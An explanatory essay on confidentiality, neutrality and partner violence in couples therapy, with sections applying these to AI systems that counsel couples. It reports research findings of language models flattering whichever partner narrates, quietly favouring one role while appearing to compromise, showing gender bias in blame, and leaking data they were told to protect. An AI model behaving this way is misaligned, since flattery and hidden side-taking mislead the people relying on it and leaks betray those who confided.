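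When therapists use professional judgment, whether they insist on disclosure depends largely on the affair. Snyder and Doss compare a brief infidelity ten years ago with a stranger, an equally brief one two months ago with the other partner's friend during a trial separation, and a new affair that the client may or may not continue. A therapist could reasonably let the first stay secret and insist that the client disclose the third. Johnson (2015), in *Disclosure of Fidelity Secrets in a Therapeutic Setting*, generally favors disclosure but allows exceptions, such as when the deceived partner is terminally ill, when divorce is already certain, or when telling could lead to abuse.

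A secrets policy also has to cover changes in who attends. If the husband had started in individual therapy and his wife joined later, he would have mentioned the affair under a promise of secrecy that doesn't work in joint therapy. One solution that Snyder and Doss describe is for the therapist to see the wife alone at least once, then begin joint sessions on the explicit agreement that the affair will be disclosed within the first few. Another is to refer the couple to a therapist who has never met either of them.

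### When the secret is a health risk

Now suppose the husband has caught a sexually transmitted infection from his colleague and is still having unprotected sex with his wife. Therapists who disagree about whether she has a right to know about the affair can agree that she needs to know about the infection, because she can't protect herself from a risk she is unaware of.

The legal argument usually starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Snyder and Doss review a dispute over whether this duty extends to HIV. Some professional associations said that clinicians may or even must act when an identifiable person is at significant risk, has no reason to suspect it, and won't hear about it from the client. Schlossberger and Hecker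 answered that a therapist has no duty to prevent a danger that the law permits the client to pose. At the time, many states didn't require people with HIV to tell their sexual partners.

Melchert and Patterson proposed in 1999 that therapists break an HIV-positive client's confidentiality in only two situations, which Snyder and Doss also describe. In one, the client is taking high-risk actions, the partners don't know the client has tested positive, and attempts to persuade the client to tell them have failed. In the other, the client is taking high-risk actions and says they intend to infect someone. Melchert and Patterson found that no state then required health professionals to warn a partner, and very few protected therapists who did.

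These sources are old, so a therapist today has to check current state law. A positive HIV test also no longer shows that a partner is in danger, because a person whose treatment keeps the virus at undetectable levels doesn't transmit it through sex.

A signed no-secrets policy helps here because the therapist may already have the husband's permission to tell his wife and so not need to argue from *Tarasoff*, though some states have special rules on HIV information. It is hard to warn the wife about the infection without revealing the affair, because even if the therapist tells her only that she should get tested, she'll presumably want to know why.

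### The argument over no-secrets policies

The therapist Ben Caldwell used to have couples sign a no-secrets policy to avoid being drawn into their secrets, but later gave it up. In *How keeping secrets can help couples therapy succeed*, Caldwell (2024) says that clients still had secrets but now kept them from the therapist too, including things that should have shaped the treatment. Very few reported violence, although research finds it common among couples. When affairs came out, they surprised Caldwell as much as the other partner.

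Caldwell now asks couples to agree that the therapist has "the right but not the obligation" to share what either says alone. Caldwell reports that couples immediately became more honest during assessment, often because the person with the secret badly wanted the partner to know but feared destroying the relationship. Caldwell and that person could then plan how and when to tell the partner. Caldwell admits sometimes having to pretend not to know something under the new policy and, on rare occasions, revealing a secret too early by mistake.

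Caldwell's old policy, like the new one, only reserved the right to bring things up. The two permissions are nearly identical on paper, so the change must lie in how Caldwell explained the policy and what clients expected to follow. That makes the improvement harder to copy, because clients confide under the new policy when they trust Caldwell not to use the permission rashly.

Johnson set out the case for disclosure nine years earlier, drawing mainly on work by the therapist Mark Butler and colleagues. In this view, a therapist owes both partners equal advocacy, and someone who doesn't know about an affair can't freely decide whether to stay. By keeping the secret, the therapist and the unfaithful partner make that decision for them. The secret can also last indefinitely, and Johnson says the deceit can do more damage than the affair. A therapist writing in Psychotherapy Networker's *Affair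 Repair* gives similar reasons for having required disclosure early in their career. They valued honesty and didn't want a secret to draw them into an alliance with one spouse.

As a compromise, I think a therapist can accept Caldwell's point about how secrets come to light without agreeing that therapists may keep them indefinitely. Temporary confidentiality gives the husband a reason to speak and time to prepare, and it lets his wife learn the secret before she has spent a year in therapy.

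### Evidence on hidden and revealed affairs

Therapists seem to prefer using professional judgment about secrets. In a 2007 mail survey of 160 randomly selected clinical members of AAMFT, most said they told clients they would do this. The most common secrets were affairs, wanting a divorce, and online infidelity. Most of the therapists did not get the written consent that 2.2 requires for sharing information between partners. A quarter had received a client complaint about how they handled a secret, and complaints were about equally common whichever policy the therapist followed. That is weak evidence that the policies work equally well, because a spouse who never learns of a secret can't complain that the therapist kept it.

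Johnson cites another survey, by Butler and colleagues, in which 95% of therapists said they would rarely or never tell the deceived spouse about a secret infidelity. These therapists may still press the unfaithful partner to confess, or may end the therapy themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% would keep the secret and continue treating the couple.

Mark and Schuman (2020), in *A Scoping Review of the Practice Recommendations of Secrets in Couple’s Therapy*, found seven peer-reviewed articles in English that advised therapists on secrets. They conclude that the evidence supports professional judgment, and recommend combining it with a clear written policy that clients sign. Seven articles of recommendations are weak evidence for choosing between policies. Snyder and Doss had pointed out that comparing them properly would require controlled studies in which therapists handled disclosure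 differently.

The closest thing to outcome evidence comes from a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 134 married couples to one of two kinds of behavioral couple therapy, with up to 26 free sessions. In *Infidelity in Couples Seeking Marital Therapy*, Atkins, Yi and colleagues (2005) identified 19 couples with an affair. In five of them, the unfaithful partner never told the spouse about the affair during therapy. Two of the five had told the therapist in an individual session, said the affair was over, and didn't want their spouse to know. The other three told nobody until therapy had ended.

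Another paper on the trial, *Infidelity and behavioral couple therapy* (2005), found that the couples with affairs began therapy more distressed than the others. Those who revealed the affair before or during therapy then improved more than couples without an affair. Price reports in *Admitting Infidelity Might Save Your Marriage* that five years later, 43% of the couples with a revealed affair had divorced, compared with 80% of those with a secret one.

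The percentages come from very few couples. About six of the fourteen couples with a revealed affair divorced, compared with four of the five with a secret one. If secrecy made no difference to divorce, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18% of the time. Psychotherapy Notes' *Non-groundbreaking study* adds that if just three more couples had hidden an affair from everyone and stayed married, the divorce rate for secret affairs would fall to 50%. It also suggests that divorce may have led people to admit their affairs, since they have less reason to hide one once the marriage is over. The account by Atkins and colleagues weakens that objection, because two of the five had confided in the therapist during the initial assessment and three told a researcher at an assessment after therapy, probably before most of the divorces.

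Secrecy may not have harmed these marriages, because no one assigned couples to reveal or conceal secrets, and people may confess when they think the marriage can survive it. Even if secrecy did cause harm, the result is weak evidence about therapists who keep secrets, because in three of the five cases the therapist didn't know.

Other studies don't settle the matter. *Outcomes of couples with infidelity in a community-based sample of couple therapy* (2010) followed a much larger group in Germany and Austria, 145 couples who reported infidelity and 385 who came for other reasons. The couples with infidelity started out more distressed and more depressed but kept improving. This is encouraging about therapy after an affair, but the study doesn't compare secret affairs with revealed ones. PsyPost's *When doubt creeps in* describes a survey in which marital satisfaction was lowest among people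 whose partner knew about their infidelity, lower than among those whose infidelity was secret. The pain of discovery could explain this, or the affairs people discover could tend to be the worse ones.

### Mediators and lawyers

Two other professions handle this problem in opposite ways. Under Standard V of the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American organizations adopted in 2005, a mediator who meets privately with one party may not convey what that person said, directly or indirectly, to anyone else without that person's consent. If a husband opens by offering $1,200 a month in support, then privately tells the mediator he would pay $1,800, the mediator can't tell his wife. On a strict reading of "indirectly", the mediator also can't hint to her that it would be worth holding out.

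A lawyer who represents two clients in the same matter has nearly the reverse duty. Comment 31 to the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.7 says that joint representation will almost certainly be inadequate if one client asks the lawyer to keep relevant information from the other. The lawyer should warn both clients at the outset that information will be shared and that the lawyer will have to withdraw if either wants something material kept from the other. Clients can agree to limited exceptions.

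In *A. v. B.* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a law firm to tell a wife that her husband had a child outside the marriage. The firm had drafted wills for the couple together and then learned of the child through another client's paternity claim. The wife's will left property to her husband, so some of it might eventually have gone to a child she had never heard of.

The rules about secrets differ because the jobs differ. A mediator advises neither party, and each knows the other may be withholding something. Joint clients rely on their lawyer to use everything the lawyer knows for the benefit of each. A couples therapist also has two clients but, much like a mediator, depends on people speaking candidly in private. This may explain why therapists have several policies instead of one.

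### Refusals that give the secret away

The developer of an AI system with a private channel for each partner faces the same choice, and has to make it before either partner types anything. Suppose the developer promises, as a mediator does, that the system won't pass on anything from one channel to the other. The husband mentions his affair in his channel, and the wife asks in hers whether he is seeing someone else.

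The system might refuse to answer, but its refusal can itself be evidence. Say that before asking, the wife thinks there is a 10% chance that he is hiding an affair. If there is one, the system always refuses. If there isn't, it usually says that he has mentioned nothing of the kind, but refuses 20% of the time out of general caution. Out of 100 wives in her position, 10 have husbands with an affair, and all 10 get a refusal. Of the other 90, 18 get one. So 28 wives get a refusal, and 10 of them have a husband who is having an affair:

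0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.10 / 0.28 ≈ 36%

One polite refusal has more than tripled the probability that there is a secret. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the system refuses when there is no secret.

| Refusals when there is no affair | Probability of an affair after one refusal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Only the policy in the last row protects the husband completely. If the system refuses every question of this kind, regardless of what information it has, the wife learns nothing from a refusal and the probability of an affair stays at 10%. Refusing at random most of the time is a poor substitute because she can ask again. If the system makes a new random choice each time and refuses 20% of the time when there is no affair, a second refusal raises the probability to about 74%.

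Faithful partners can also undermine the rule by trying to be helpful. Suppose the system lets a husband authorize it to say he isn't having an affair. If nine in ten faithful husbands do this, a refusal to answer raises the probability of an affair to about 53%, because most faithful husbands have already been cleared. So the rule has to stop the system from clearing anyone, even with permission, though a husband can still tell his wife himself.

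A system that gives every user the same refusal can still help. It can explain that it never reveals what either partner has told it privately, and offer to help her ask him. If it had read his messages, saying that it doesn't know would be a lie. A therapist who wants to end joint work without exposing an affair has the same difficulty, but can't respond uniformly, because that would mean ending therapy with every couple.

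### Advice shaped by a secret

A system that refuses to answer direct questions about one partner's secret can still let that secret influence its advice to the other. Suppose a husband has told the system about an affair, and his wife asks only whether to put her inheritance into a house the two of them would own together. Without his confession, the system might have discussed mortgage rates and how well the plan suits them. Instead, it might suggest keeping the inheritance in her own name for a year, or start asking how much she trusts him. It hasn't disclosed anything, and every sentence is defensible as ordinary caution, but the confession has changed the advice she gets. If she later learns of the affair, she can reread the conversation and see that the system had probably been told.

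Computer-security researchers have a strict test for this, called noninterference. Let x be everything in the wife's channel and s whatever the husband has said in his. The system passes if, for every possible answer,

P(answer | x, s) = P(answer | x)

In other words, the probability of each possible answer to the wife must be the same whatever the husband said. A filter that searches finished replies for forbidden facts doesn't guarantee this. It would catch the word "affair" but could easily miss that the AI has started bringing up separate bank accounts. Telling the model to keep the secret isn't enough either, since models in Muses-Bench sometimes leaked data they had been told to protect.

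Passing the test disadvantages the wife. The system gives her the same advice about her inheritance that it would give if her husband were faithful, even though it has stored evidence of his infidelity, which makes that advice worse. Caldwell's practice of sometimes pretending not to know raises a similar problem. Although a therapist can't unhear a confession, a developer can keep the husband's messages out of what the model reads before it answers his wife.

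### Separate systems for each partner

To keep one partner's secrets from the other, a system has to separate their information, which doesn't require separate models. Both partners can use the same model if their conversations share no memory, notes or other stored data. Giving each partner a different model doesn't guarantee separation, because both models might read a common summary of the marriage, or a third program might read both channels and control what each model raises.

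With full separation, the wife's system has no information about the affair, so it isn't hiding anything from her. It may still give her bad advice, but so might a friend who hasn't heard about the affair. The arrangement has the same limitation as two individual therapists who never speak to each other. If both partners privately favor a trial separation, neither system can detect the agreement, though discovering such overlap is a major reason to hold private conversations with both sides.

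A developer could let each partner choose which messages to share with the other. The husband's system might draft a sentence saying he would consider living apart for three months, and send it only after he approves the exact wording. This is close to the specific written permission in 2.2 and gives him more control than a form he signed months earlier, but it also lets him keep the affair secret for as long as he likes.

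Full separation is hardest to defend in the infection case. The wife's system has no information about the infection, so it can't warn her. The husband's system can urge him to get treatment, stop having unprotected sex and tell her, but it has no way to reach her if he ignores the advice.

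## Neutrality and taking sides

Suppose a husband lends his brother $8,000 from the couple's savings, and his wife finds out a month later from a bank statement. They see a couples therapist, and both expect the therapist to be neutral. Neutrality could mean having no opinion on who was right about the loan, giving both partners equal time and attention, or having no preference about whether they stay together or separate. It could also mean equal concern, caring as much about how things turn out for her as for him.

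A therapist can be neutral in one of these senses without the others. A therapist who thinks the husband was wrong to hide the loan has an opinion, but can still care about both spouses equally. Equal concern can also conflict with equal time. If he talks easily and she needs a while to get started, she may need more than half the hour. Equal time doesn't guarantee fair treatment either, since she could spend her thirty minutes defending herself.

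The AAMFT rule that clients make their own decisions about divorce comes close to requiring neutrality between staying and separating. It doesn't bar therapists from having a view of the loan. Other writers use "neutrality" more loosely. Crespo, in *Common Issues in Couples Therapy*, warns that one partner's private disclosure of an affair may impede the neutrality that the therapist's role requires. The therapist could still give both partners equal time, so the worry is presumably that the therapist ends up helping one partner deceive the other, which is a failure of equal concern.

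### The Milan group, Cecchin and Boszormenyi-Nagy

In *Hypothesizing--circularity--neutrality* (1980), the Milan family therapists Mara Selvini Palazzoli, Luigi Boscolo, Gianfranco Cecchin and Giuliana Prata made neutrality one of their three guidelines for running a session. They defined it by its effect on the family, who shouldn't be able to say afterwards whose side the therapist was on. The therapist achieves this by constantly switching alliances. A person asked to comment on the others briefly feels like the therapist's ally, until the therapist asks someone else to do the same.

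The questions come from the guideline of circularity, the idea that each person's behavior both affects and responds to everyone else's. With the couple above, a Milan therapist might ask the wife, "When he gets off the phone with his brother, what do you do?" and then ask the husband, "And when she goes quiet like that, what do you do?" The therapist offers no view on whether the husband should have made the loan. The method suits families better than couples, because a daughter can comment on her parents as an onlooker, while both members of a couple are parties to the fight.

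Tomm's *Interventive Interviewing* reports that therapists accepted hypothesizing easily but had more trouble understanding circularity and neutrality. Many took neutrality to mean being cold or uninvolved. Cecchin's *Hypothesising, circularity and neutrality revisited* (1987) recast neutrality as curiosity. A therapist who has settled on one explanation, such as that the husband is dishonest, stops asking questions, and the husband notices. A curious therapist might say to him, "I'd like to understand how this became something you couldn't mention at home." The therapist may still suspect dishonesty but treats it as one of several possible explanations.

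The psychiatrist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy took nearly the opposite approach. In his method, multidirected partiality, the therapist openly takes each person's side in turn, including people who aren't there. The therapist might tell the wife, "It was your money too, and you had a right to be asked," and a few minutes later tell the husband, "Your brother paid your rent for two years, and I can see why you couldn't refuse him. But you still have to explain why she had to learn it from the bank." The therapist then speaks up for the brother, who may not know that the money he borrowed was also the wife's.

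After a Milan session, neither partner should feel that the therapist was particularly on their side, whereas with Boszormenyi-Nagy's multidirected partiality, each should have felt at some point that the therapist was. A therapist using his approach can also have an opinion about the loan, because taking the husband's side includes holding him to what he owes his wife.

### Split alliances

Partners form their own view of whose side the therapist is on, whatever the therapist intends. In their chapter on couples in the book by Bisson and colleagues, Chang and Freeman-Cruz describe a woman, Faith, whose therapist is experienced and well regarded. She says he lets the couple go on and sometimes seems more positive toward her partner, Rob. Chang also watched a trainee listen to a mother berate her teenage son over his criminal behavior. The trainee told her how terrible it must feel to see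 him violate the values she had taught him. This ordinary empathy would have been fine in individual therapy, but the son sat seething.

Researchers call it a split alliance when one client trusts the therapist much more than another does. Chang and Freeman-Cruz recommend measuring it with the System for Observing Family Therapy Alliances (SOFTA), which covers how safe clients feel, whether they share a sense of purpose, how engaged they are, and how connected they feel to the therapist. Observers watch a session and score behavior from −3 to +3. If Rob scores +2 on connection and Faith scores −1, the alliance is split by three points. Other researchers give each partner a questionnaire and compare the scores.

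In a 2018 meta-analysis of 48 studies of couple and family therapy, Myrna Friedlander and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 between the strength of the alliance and the outcome. Their 2011 meta-analysis of 24 studies had found 0.26. In 2018 they also analyzed seven studies of split or unbalanced alliances separately and found that more uneven alliances went with worse outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.32 (a standardized difference, d, of 0.67). If half of all couples had a split alliance and half of all couples improved, a correlation of that size would mean that about 66% of couples without a split improved, compared with 34% of those with one.

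Seven studies aren't many, and the correlation doesn't show that splits cause bad outcomes. A partner who has already decided to leave may dislike the therapist and also get divorced, without the dislike causing the divorce. A difference score also ignores how much the partners trust the therapist. If both distrust the therapist equally, there is no split, but the therapy is probably in worse trouble than Faith's.

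### The feminist objection

In 1978 the psychologist Rachel Hare-Mustin argued that family therapists who took traditional roles for granted helped preserve those roles. Virginia Goldner and other feminist therapists developed the criticism in the 1980s, arguing that a therapist who treats unequal partners the same helps the stronger one.

A therapist who is neutral about the outcome isn't neutral in effect, because when talks fail, the partner who prefers the existing arrangement gets it. For example, a wife who gave up her job when the children were born may now want to go back to work, while her husband likes things as they are. If the therapist gives them equal time and offers no opinion, and they fail to agree, she stays at home with the children. Both partners also know that he can leave more easily than she can because he has a salary.

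Goldner objected in particular to circular explanation. A Milan therapist might say that a husband withdraws because his wife complains, and that she complains because he withdraws. This may be accurate, but it holds two people equally responsible when they don't have equal power to change things. In the extreme case, the therapist asks what a woman did just before her husband hit her. Most therapists now accept that abuse is a reason to drop neutrality.

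In less extreme cases, the most practical reply from defenders of neutrality is that a therapist who openly sides with the wife may lose the husband. He can stop coming, which leaves her in the same marriage without a therapist. The findings on split alliances give this worry some support. Defenders can also point out that therapists misjudge who is weaker. The husband may earn more and still be the one who is afraid of the next argument, and looking for inequality between the sexes won't show which partner is weaker in a couple of two women. A feminist therapist can answer that the remedy is to ask about the particular couple, including who controls the money, who gets interrupted and who could afford to leave.

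The objection is strong against equal time and against having no opinion, but much weaker against equal concern, which may itself require unequal treatment. Chang and Freeman-Cruz say that family therapists have an added obligation to keep the more powerful members from dominating. Multidirected partiality can accommodate this too, because a therapist can take the husband's side in turn and still ask more of him than of his wife. The therapist could spend most of a session on her plans for work, and press him on what he would do to make them possible, without caring about him any less.

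### How an AI system loses neutrality in a joint conversation

When two partners type into one conversation, one of them has to go first. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) had language models decide 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Each model read one argument for each party. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from deciding by coin toss.

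Other tasks produce similar effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), models picked the better of two summaries, and swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of their choices. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that in debates between AI agents, a strong agent influenced the final answer much more when it spoke first than when it spoke last. None of these experiments involved couples. But a couple can't avoid the problem by taking turns, because the partner who starts also decides what the fight is about. For example, she may start with the loan he kept secret, while he would have started with the way she talks about his family.

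The partner who writes better may also have an advantage. Suttle and Lillis used four models of differing ability as advocates and assigned them to the parties at random, so each advocate would win half the time if argument quality made no difference. The stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis also tried giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones make the same points as the stronger ones. The gap changed little for most judges. They take this as a sign that presentation matters, as well as which points an advocate raises.

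Suttle and Lillis point out that courts are supposed to be open to persuasion. That openness is less of a virtue in a system that helps couples. A husband may write four tidy paragraphs about family loyalty while his wife writes "you lied to me." Her message contains the more important fact, and a good therapist would ask her to say more.

A partner who writes in a second language has a further handicap, although direct evidence on couples is lacking. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' verdicts on everyday conflicts changed when the stories were translated. For their own experiment, which was about gender, the researchers took 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote each one with every combination of male and female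 for the narrator and the other person.

Switching a person's gender changed 5% to 19% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and most of the changes favored women. In one story, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree is worth the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds that a model would blame the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2, and the effect was stronger in relationship conflicts. The models may have learned something like the feminist therapists' concern for the weaker partner, but they apply it based on gender, regardless of who has the money.

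A model may also have more information from one partner than from the other. If the wife has complained to it for three months before her husband joins, the conversation already contains her account of his character when he sends his first message. Therapists face a smaller version of this problem whenever one family member makes the first phone call. Chang handles it by asking the parent who called to repeat what was said on the call in front of the teenager, who listens for anything to disagree with. If the wife agrees, an AI system could similarly summarize for both partners what she has told it.

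A model's side-taking may not be visible in its answer. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small to mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of answers. When they were only given a task, half of their answers didn't mention it. In 45% of answers they followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but 35% of those still leaned toward one role. The order of the roles made little difference, unlike in the legal cases. Roles in a prompt differ from real people, but a couple who ask for a fair plan to repay the loan could easily get a lopsided one that reads like a compromise.

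Neutral wording is poor evidence of neutrality. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) describe AI mediators of online quarrels as strong on neutrality, but their comparison with human mediators relies on measures such as sentence length, toxic words and how often a reply uses "you". A mediator could score well on all of these while agreeing with the husband every time.

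### When the narrator changes

When only one partner is in the conversation, the model has only one account of the conflict. It could try to imagine the absent partner's side, but people at least are bad at this. *ASIDE* (2026) cites 25 experiments in which asking another person for their view improved accuracy, while trying to imagine it did not. Models also tend to fill in what they haven't been told. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) analyzed 72 answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini about ambiguous situations, such as what somebody's behavior meant. The models overwhelmingly settled on an interpretation instead of leaving the matter open, and they aligned with the narrator more often when the account was in the first person.

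In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of whether a model's verdict depends on who tells the story. They took 1,591 posts from the same Reddit forum in which readers had agreed that the narrator was not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. Eleven models then judged both versions. On average, they found neither narrator at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for a small Llama model. If each partner in a couple consulted one of the worse models alone, both would often get a verdict in their favor.

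Some of those double acquittals may be reasonable. A retelling from the wrongdoer's side can add excuses or soften what happened, and a judge should respond to different facts. Cheng and colleagues also ran their tests in 2025, when several of the models were already old. Newer ones may do better, but Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 25% of conversations about relationships. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage with that figure in May 2026.

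van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept the narrator's side and changed only the voice. Their models judged 2,939 posts from the forum, then the same posts rewritten in the third person or in a plainer first person. This changed 24% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits such as a different location. A model thus doesn't need a new side of the story to change its mind.

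The prompt mattered even more. When the researchers asked the models for a verdict and then an explanation, the models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases. When the researchers just pasted in the story, the models did so in 9% of cases and mostly offered support and practical advice. People who confide in a chatbot about their marriage usually do something closer to pasting in the story, so tests that demand a verdict may understate how often a model sides with its user.

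### The narrator-swap test

A developer can test for this by taking 100 disputes between partners A and B and writing each one twice with the same facts, once as A would tell it and once as B would. If the model sides with A in 70 disputes when A narrates and in 30 when B does, changing the narrator has changed the rate at which it sides with A by 40 percentage points.

With a 40-point gap, the verdict could have changed in anywhere from 40 to all 100 of the disputes. It would have changed in 40 if the model sided with A both times in 30 disputes, with B both times in another 30, and with the narrator both times in the remaining 40. It would have changed in all 100 if the model sided with the narrator both times in 70 disputes and against the narrator both times in the other 30. To find the actual number, the developer has to compare the two verdicts for each dispute. It also helps to run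 each version several times, because models sometimes give different verdicts on an identical story. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, this happened in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model.

A large gap is a bad sign, but a model can have no gap and still be unfair. Suppose that A is the wife in every dispute, and compare four models:

| Model | Sides with A when A narrates | Sides with A when B narrates | Gap | Verdicts that change |
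|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward the narrator | 70 | 30 | 40 | 40 to 100 |
| Tosses a coin | About 50 | About 50 | About 0 | About 50 |
| Always blames neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always sides with the wife | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing individual verdicts reveals a model that picks sides by coin flip, but a model that always blames neither partner still passes because it is perfectly consistent. It would tell the wife whose husband hid the loan that both of them have understandable feelings, and it would say the same if he had emptied the account and lied about it for a year. The study of summaries has a similar weakness, because its overall measure counts a judge as consistent if it answers "equal" in both orders. But that study also reports how often a judge picks the same winner both times, and a narrator-swap test should likewise report how often the model sides with the same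 partner.

A model that always sides with the wife also gives the same verdict whichever partner is narrating, so a test that changed only the narrator would miss the bias that Sharma and colleagues found. To find it, a developer has to swap the partners' genders as well. The measure used by Cheng and colleagues counts a pair as a failure only when the model clears both narrators, so a model that blamed every narrator would get a perfect score.

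Including disputes with a reasonably clear answer would expose a model that always blames neither partner. If one partner has secretly spent the other's inheritance, a fair model should identify who did wrong, whoever tells the story. It should also find no one at fault when a couple merely want different holidays. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models' verdicts that no one was at fault flipped in 54% of cases when the wording changed, more often than any other kind of verdict.

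Therapists seldom give verdicts, and a sycophancy test may penalize something they do on purpose. Cheng and colleagues also found that models emotionally validated both narrators in 60% of pairs, which they count as sycophancy. Boszormenyi-Nagy's therapist validates each partner too, but while the other is listening, and tells each what they owe. A chatbot that validates them separately leaves each with support for their own side, unaware that the other got the same. It can also take sides without giving a verdict, for instance by asking the husband why his family matters so much to him and the wife why she gets so angry about money.

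## Violence, coercion and unequal power

The rules on clients, secrets and neutrality assume that both partners can speak honestly and go home safely afterwards. When one partner is abusive, following these rules can get the other hurt. In a joint session, partners voice their complaints in front of each other. McCollum and Stith (2008), in *Couples Treatment for IPV*, describe critics' fear that a wife may take her husband's agreement to therapy as a sign that it is safe to talk, and that he may retaliate afterwards because she embarrassed him.

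A therapist's neutrality can also do harm. As feminist critics warned, a neutral therapist can treat a husband's violence as a problem the couple share and make his wife partly responsible for controlling it. *When Intimate Partner Violence Meets Same Sex Couples* describes research that found this in couple therapy, where violence was labelled "couple issues" and victims found it harder to leave. Under a no-secrets policy, a wife who says privately that she has rented a room across town has already given the therapist permission to tell her husband. The therapist also can't treat her safety and his wish to keep her at home as competing goals to balance.

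### Coercive control and fights that turn violent

Coercive control is a pattern of domination by threats, monitoring, isolation or restriction, with or without physical violence. In 1995 the sociologist Michael Johnson distinguished violence that enforces such a pattern from situational violence, in which an argument escalates and one or both partners hit. A man who checks his wife's mileage, keeps her bank card and once choked her is controlling her. If a couple shove each other during a fight about the husband's drinking and are both ashamed the next morning, the violence is probably situational.

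McCollum and Stith summarize research that found situational violence to be less frequent within a couple, less severe, less one-sided and less likely to escalate than controlling violence. Either kind can kill, and a therapist who counts only injuries may misjudge which kind it is, because a man who controls his partner by holding the bank card may rarely need to hit anyone. Littlechild, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Interventions for Intimate Partner Violence*, recommend thinking of a continuum instead of two separate categories. That seems right, since a controlling partner can also get into ordinary fights that turn violent.

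### Screening

A therapist has to talk to each partner alone to find out which kind of violence a couple has. The Australian Psychological Society suggests seeing the woman first. It also suggests giving both partners an inventory of abusive acts, because differences between their answers can show that the man is playing down the violence. If therapists interview partners separately in every case, they can ask for a separate interview without alerting a violent partner to their suspicions.

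The therapist then asks about fear as well as injury: whether either partner has needed a doctor after a fight, and whether either is afraid of what will happen after the session. The therapist also asks who controls the money and what happens when one of them wants to see friends. The American Counseling Association lists jealousy, isolation and financial control among the topics to ask about. It also warns that clients may underreport violence and says therapists should keep assessing it throughout treatment.

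Short questionnaires can help detect abuse. The US Preventive Services Task Force advises American doctors on which screening tests to use. Its *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) covers nine questionnaires about abuse in the past year, including HITS (Hurt, Insult, Threaten, Scream) and the Woman Abuse Screening Tool. They identified 26% to 87% of people who had been abused (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80% to 97% of those who had not (specificity).

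The HARK questionnaire, whose four questions cover humiliation, fear, rape and physical violence, has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If 150 of 1,000 women had experienced abuse in the past year, a typical rate in American primary care, HARK would identify 120 of them and miss 30. It would also wrongly flag about 43 of the other 850, so about 74% of the women it flagged would have experienced abuse, compared with 4% of those it didn't flag. If the rate among women in couples therapy were 40%, about 12% of those it didn't flag would have experienced abuse.

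These figures apply to screening in private. Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, tested the questions in London waiting rooms and excluded women who had come with another adult. Men are harder to screen, and in one study of 53 men that the USPSTF cites, two questionnaires each detected less than half of the physical abuse.

Screening misses some victims of partner violence, so Todahl, Nekkanti and Schnabler (2024), in *Universal Screening and Education*, recommend educating all clients about it. That way, a woman who denies being abused still learns where to get help.

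After the interviews, the therapist decides whether to proceed with joint sessions, work with the partners separately, or refer them. The table is based mainly on practices McCollum and Stith found in programs for violent couples.

| What the interviews show | Usual decision |
|---|---|
| No violence, and neither partner is afraid | Joint sessions, with further private checks |
| Minor violence during arguments, no fear, and both want to stay | Joint treatment aimed at ending the violence, with a therapist trained in it |
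| One partner is afraid or can't speak freely in front of the other | Separate work before joint sessions, or instead of them |
| Severe injury, weapons or a pattern of control | No joint sessions, a safety plan, and referral to domestic-violence specialists |

The second row is the most disputed. The American Counseling Association advises against joint therapy whenever there is partner violence. But *A Qualitative Study of Couple Therapy Exclusion Practices* (2026) found that ten of twelve expert clinicians were willing to treat couples in which both partners had been physically violent within about the past six months. They wanted separate, in-depth discussions with each partner first, and complained of a lack of guidelines.

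### Trials of joint treatment

Critics of joint treatment have greatly influenced policy. McCollum and Stith cite a 2005 analysis of American state standards for batterer programs, in which 68% of the states with standards banned couples treatment during the main program. Supporters reply that many violent couples stay together anyway, and that if only the man gets treatment, the couple still have the same fights about money and children. In one older estimate, 50% to 70% of assaulted women stayed with their partner or went back. The usual alternative is a program for perpetrators, but Punzo and Velotti (2026), in *Interventions for Perpetrators of Intimate Partner Violence*, report that many studies of these programs find little or no reduction in violence, and that the effects shrink as the studies get more rigorous.

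McCollum and Stith review several joint programs, including one they helped develop for couples with mild to moderate violence in which both partners want to stay together. The partners attend separate sessions for most of the first six weeks, where they make safety plans and learn to call a time-out. Each later session begins and ends with separate meetings. In the opening meetings, a therapist asks about new violence and can keep a couple out of that day's joint session. In the closing meetings, the therapist makes sure both partners feel safe and calm before they leave.

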